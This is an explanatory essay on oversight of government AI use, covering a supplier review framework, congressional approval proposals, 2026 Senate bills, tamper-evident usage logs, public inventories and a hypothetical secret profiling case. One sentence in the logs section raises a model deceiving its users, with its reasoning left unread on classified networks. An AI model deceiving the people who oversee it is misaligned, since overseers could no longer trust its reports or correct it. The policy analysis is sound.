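Monitoring computing power is better suited to identifying which companies need closer oversight. For that purpose, a fairer rule would require whoever owns the computers, including companies that train models for themselves, to report every training run above a certain size.

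## Proposals to oversee government use of AI

Most proposals for monitoring AI developers rely on a government that can demand records or send in inspectors. When the government is itself the user, oversight has to come from the company that supplies the model, another branch of government, or the public.

All three face the problem named in the title of Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, which Patel (2025) reviews in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*. It is hard to tell why an AI system gives a particular answer, and national security agencies use such systems where outsiders can't see them.

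### A review body inside the supplier

The most detailed plan for a supplier comes from Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In March 2026, while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work, Turner drafted 25 pages of company rules and contract language. Turner later published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

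The framework sets two red lines, which are uses the company would refuse to support. One forbids systems that select and attack targets unless a person exercises real control over each attack, and approving recommendations that arrive too fast to judge doesn't count as control. The other forbids turning bulk data into profiles of people who are not already under investigation. Analysing an individual would require a judge's approval if that person is a US citizen, a permanent resident or anyone else in the United States. Data bought from commercial brokers is not exempt.

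A seven-member body would check contracts against these red lines. At least four members would come from AI research. Two would come from the teams that handle government work, and they would have to recuse themselves from contracts their own teams had negotiated or managed. The seventh would be someone from outside AI, such as an expert on the law of war.

If a contract might cross a red line, the body would have ten working days to review it before signing, and could take ten more. This period would begin only when the body had complete documents, so the delay could be longer than four weeks. Other government contracts, such as those for translation or logistics, could start immediately, and the body would review them within 15 working days.

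The body could object to a contract but not block it. The chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead after explaining why in writing. If six of the seven members still objected, or five in cases involving targeting, they could send the dispute to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act.

Surveillance cases are hard to escalate because only five members come from outside the government teams, so the required sixth vote has to come from one of the two members inside them. If both recused themselves, escalation would be impossible. Turner may not have minded much, since the appeal to the board was one of the provisions included to be negotiated away.

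Turner relies more on disclosure inside the company. A yearly report would tell all AI staff how often leaders had overruled the body. Employees could also ask about the project they were working on, and could leave it without penalty if leaders had overruled an objection to it. The findings would be legally privileged, though. Turner presents this as protection against lawsuits, which might help persuade executives, but it also means the public would learn very little.

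The framework is strictest about classified networks that have no connection to the supplier. The supplier could provide them with only narrow models, such as one for translation, after removing other abilities as thoroughly as it could. Licences would expire after 12 months. Anything close to a red line would have to run where the supplier could monitor it and suspend service within 72 hours.

Two or three members with security clearances would review secret contracts and give the others an unclassified summary. Turner argues that such summaries belong to the company and that the government has no authority to classify them. The government might well disagree, since a summary can reveal secret parts of a contract.

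### How Google received the framework

Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, writes that experts in military and surveillance law suggested improvements to the framework, and that one called it "actually pretty good". Turner also describes having lunch on 17 March with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing that Dean head the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea.

On 1 April Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. One of them referred Turner to junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said an answer would take months. By the end of April, Google had signed a deal that gave it no veto over lawful uses, and Turner then resigned.

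This is one side of the story, and Turner leaves out most of what other people said in private. Google may have had reasons that Turner never heard. But the outcome suggests a weakness in the design, which depended on a chief scientist willing to appoint the body and defend it. Dean left Google that summer to found a start-up. Under the framework, the body's chair would have taken over Dean's powers, but only if the body already existed.

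### Advice and consent from Congress

The US Constitution requires the president to get the Senate's "advice and consent" before appointing senior officials. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026), who works at a research group called the Institute for Law & AI, proposes something similar for AI.

O'Keefe's argument starts with soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order and have reason to, because they can go to prison for obeying it. An AI system might obey any order. It could also do the work of a whole department, so its design could matter as much as the choice of the department's head. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI weakens other checks on national security agencies, including leaks and disagreements between agencies.

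Whether a deployment counts as major would depend on what the system does, not on its cost or how much computing power it uses. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and would be hard to undo. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the country. Using AI in these areas would be illegal unless Congress had approved the particular system. Congress would give advance approval to low-risk types, such as narrow AI systems, and to the testing and development of new systems.

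To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, including its underlying models, safeguards and test results. The proposal would also cover who could use the system, for what purposes, and which later changes were allowed. Congress could negotiate, add conditions or an expiry date, and then pass an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

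A new congressional office would employ technical experts, some working for each party and some for both. Cleared staff would examine classified systems on secure computers, and members of Congress could test prototypes there. These measures address secrecy while experts study a proposal, but less well when Congress votes. Approval needs a majority in both chambers, and O'Keefe doesn't explain how much of a secret system the law would describe.

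### Bills before Congress in 2026

Two Senate bills would limit the Defense Department's use of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. It would ban the department from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. But it would require reports to Congress only when the defense secretary waives the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, so it would give nobody a new way to discover illegal profiling.

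The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand, also a Democrat, introduced in June, goes further. It lists forbidden kinds of analysis, such as mapping an American's movements or contacts, or giving them a threat score. There are exceptions, including one for counterintelligence against a specific and credible threat. The bill would also require:

- written approval from a very senior official before the military uses AI for a high-risk purpose, which includes analysing people inside the country
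- logs and records good enough for investigators to review what happened
- notice to the armed services committees 15 days before the first use in each high-risk category, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances

The notice covers a category rather than each system, so once the department had told the committees about one tool for analysing people inside the country, it might not have to tell them about the next.

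For autonomous weapons outside its exceptions, Gillibrand's bill resembles O'Keefe's proposal. The department would need a joint resolution of Congress naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. To prevent a stalemate, the bill would let a committee hold the resolution for no more than 20 days and limit Senate debate to ten hours.

Both bills cover only the Defense Department. That includes the NSA, but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

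The best chance of passing Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills was through the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. Slotkin told NOTUS in June that she expected the Senate committee's base text to include her bill (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Gillibrand planned to offer parts of hers as an amendment, according to Responsible Statecraft. A House subcommittee separately proposed a programme for reporting military AI incidents, with protection for people who disclose them (Brown, *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD*).

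Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits.

### Logs that inspectors can trust

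Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for full logs of how the government uses AI. The logs would count as federal records, which agencies can't delete at will. Software would send suspicious entries to a body outside the agency, such as a congressional committee or the court that approves intelligence surveillance.

An agency's own administrators could alter an ordinary log, so inspectors would need one that shows tampering. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. The agency sends the latest code to an inspector general at regular intervals, such as every hour. If somebody later changes an old entry, its code and every code after it change, and they no longer match the ones the inspector general holds.

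This reveals that someone changed the log, but not what the log contained before, so the inspector general would need a copy of the original as well. It also does not reveal requests that the system never logged. The agency could reduce that risk by setting up the model to answer only after recording the request.

Nobody could read every request an agency makes. If an agency made a million requests a day and software flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would still have 100 to read each day. A small team could manage that, but the review would work only if the software flagged the right requests.

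Reviewers could also use logs to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. Turner worries that on a classified network, nobody with the right training will read the model's reasoning for signs of deception.

Giving the logs to more than one overseer would be safer. The president can dismiss an inspector general, as happened at the Pentagon in 2025, but can't dismiss cleared legislators. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to have more capacity for national security work.

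### What the public can find out

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. The Treasury's inventory lists sixty at the IRS alone, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Agencies must also state whether they tell the people affected and whether those people can challenge a decision or opt out, as Tech Policy Press explains in *AI accountability starts with government transparency*.

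Inventories can prompt action. Turner's campaign at Google began partly because the Department of Homeland Security's inventory named Google as a supplier. But the entry was vague, saying only that such tools "improve the operational efficiency" of the department. In an early review of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO found that only five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use, and two had listed things that were not AI.

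The White House rules on the inventories deliberately exempt national security systems. This is the largest omission from the public list, and it covers the uses that are hardest to check in any other way.

Anyone can ask for more under the Freedom of Information Act. Forethought proposes that campaign groups systematically request contracts, decisions to deploy AI and usage logs. But the act exempts properly classified information and suppliers' trade secrets, and an agency can refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would itself be secret. Requesters can go to court. ML Strategies reports that Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, has sued four agencies over the transparency of their AI use. The four include the housing department and the government's personnel office, but no intelligence agency.

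### A secret profiling programme

Suppose an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department buys Americans' phone location records. It uses a general-purpose model on a classified network to pick out people whose movements look suspicious and build a file on each. Its lawyers have written an opinion that this is lawful. Suppose also, for the table, that each proposal is in force and that the agency complies with it.

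| Proposal | Who would learn of it | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's framework | The review body and company leaders | Before the sale | Refuse to sell |
| O'Keefe's approval law | Congress and its technical staff | Before the agency uses the system | Refuse, or set conditions |
| Gillibrand's bill | The armed services committees | 15 days before the first use of this kind | Question officials, cut funding |
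| Logs with automatic alerts | A cleared inspector or legislator | Perhaps within days of the first use | Investigate, report to Congress |
| Public inventory | Nobody | Not while the system is exempt | Nothing |
| Freedom-of-information request | Someone who already suspected it | Probably years later, if ever | Sue or publish |

The assumption that the agency complies could be wrong, because lawyers who have decided that the profiling is lawful may also decide that it needs no approval. They could call it testing, for example, or argue that it falls under Gillibrand's counterintelligence exception. The agency would then control what its overseers see, much as the nuclear-weapon states choose which plants to offer for inspection.

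A supplier is especially easy to mislead. The agency could buy a translation model under Turner's rules and retrain it to build profiles. The supplier would have no way to see this, and could only refuse to renew the licence if someone else told it.

A log is harder to evade because it records what the model did, regardless of how the agency describes it. But an inspector who reads the log might accept the agency's legal opinion and end the inquiry. Turner's framework offers a useful remedy, which is to demand the opinion itself. Inspectors and committees have a stronger claim to it than a supplier does, and they could ask another lawyer to check it.

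### Objections to outside review

A serious objection to relying on suppliers is that they lack democratic authority. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, warn that dependence on private AI moves policymaking into contracts on which the public has no say. Turner's framework partly reflects this concern, because the company could retire a red line once Congress passed a law at least as strict, but until then the red lines would still depend on unelected people.

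A supplier also has limited power after signing. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman explaining that a contractor usually can't simply terminate the contract when the government breaches it.

Critics also worry about urgent operations, such as responding to a missile attack. *Aligning Anthropic*, a blog post about the Pentagon dispute, argues that anyone could invent a dozen more such emergencies. Most of the proposals address this concern. Turner's reviews happen before a contract begins, not before each use, and the framework allows automatic defences against incoming weapons. Gillibrand's bill allows late notice.

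O'Keefe's proposal is the most vulnerable to delay in an emergency, because passing a law can take months and the plan has no faster route. Surveillance law lets the attorney general authorise an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent and then apply to a court within seven days. Congress could similarly allow an urgent AI deployment that ends automatically after a few weeks unless legislators approve it.

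O'Keefe responds to the objection that legislators lack expertise and can barely pass ordinary bills. The new congressional office would help with expertise, and judging one finished system is easier than writing rules for every possible one. On gridlock, O'Keefe mainly replies that automating the government without more oversight from Congress would be worse. That may be true, but under O'Keefe's plan a system can't be deployed if Congress deadlocks, so an opposition party could block a useful system to embarrass the president. A Congress loyal to the president might just as easily approve a dangerous one. Gillibrand's deadlines would at least force a vote, and technical staff for both parties would make it harder to hide a bad system from the minority.

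The strongest objection to leaving oversight to companies is that the government can switch suppliers. Only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms by May, according to Fortune (2026). Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the framework and that xAI would still have supplied its models, but hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out together if Google had shown some independence earlier. Competitors who agree on what they won't sell risk violating antitrust law, so Forethought suggests that employees make individual pledges instead.

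A law that limits what an agency may do with AI avoids this problem, because the limit applies whichever company supplies the model, and even if the agency downloads an open-weight model and has no supplier. The limits on profiling in Gillibrand's bill would cover that last case, but the parts that work through contracts, such as a duty on AI companies to report security incidents, would not.
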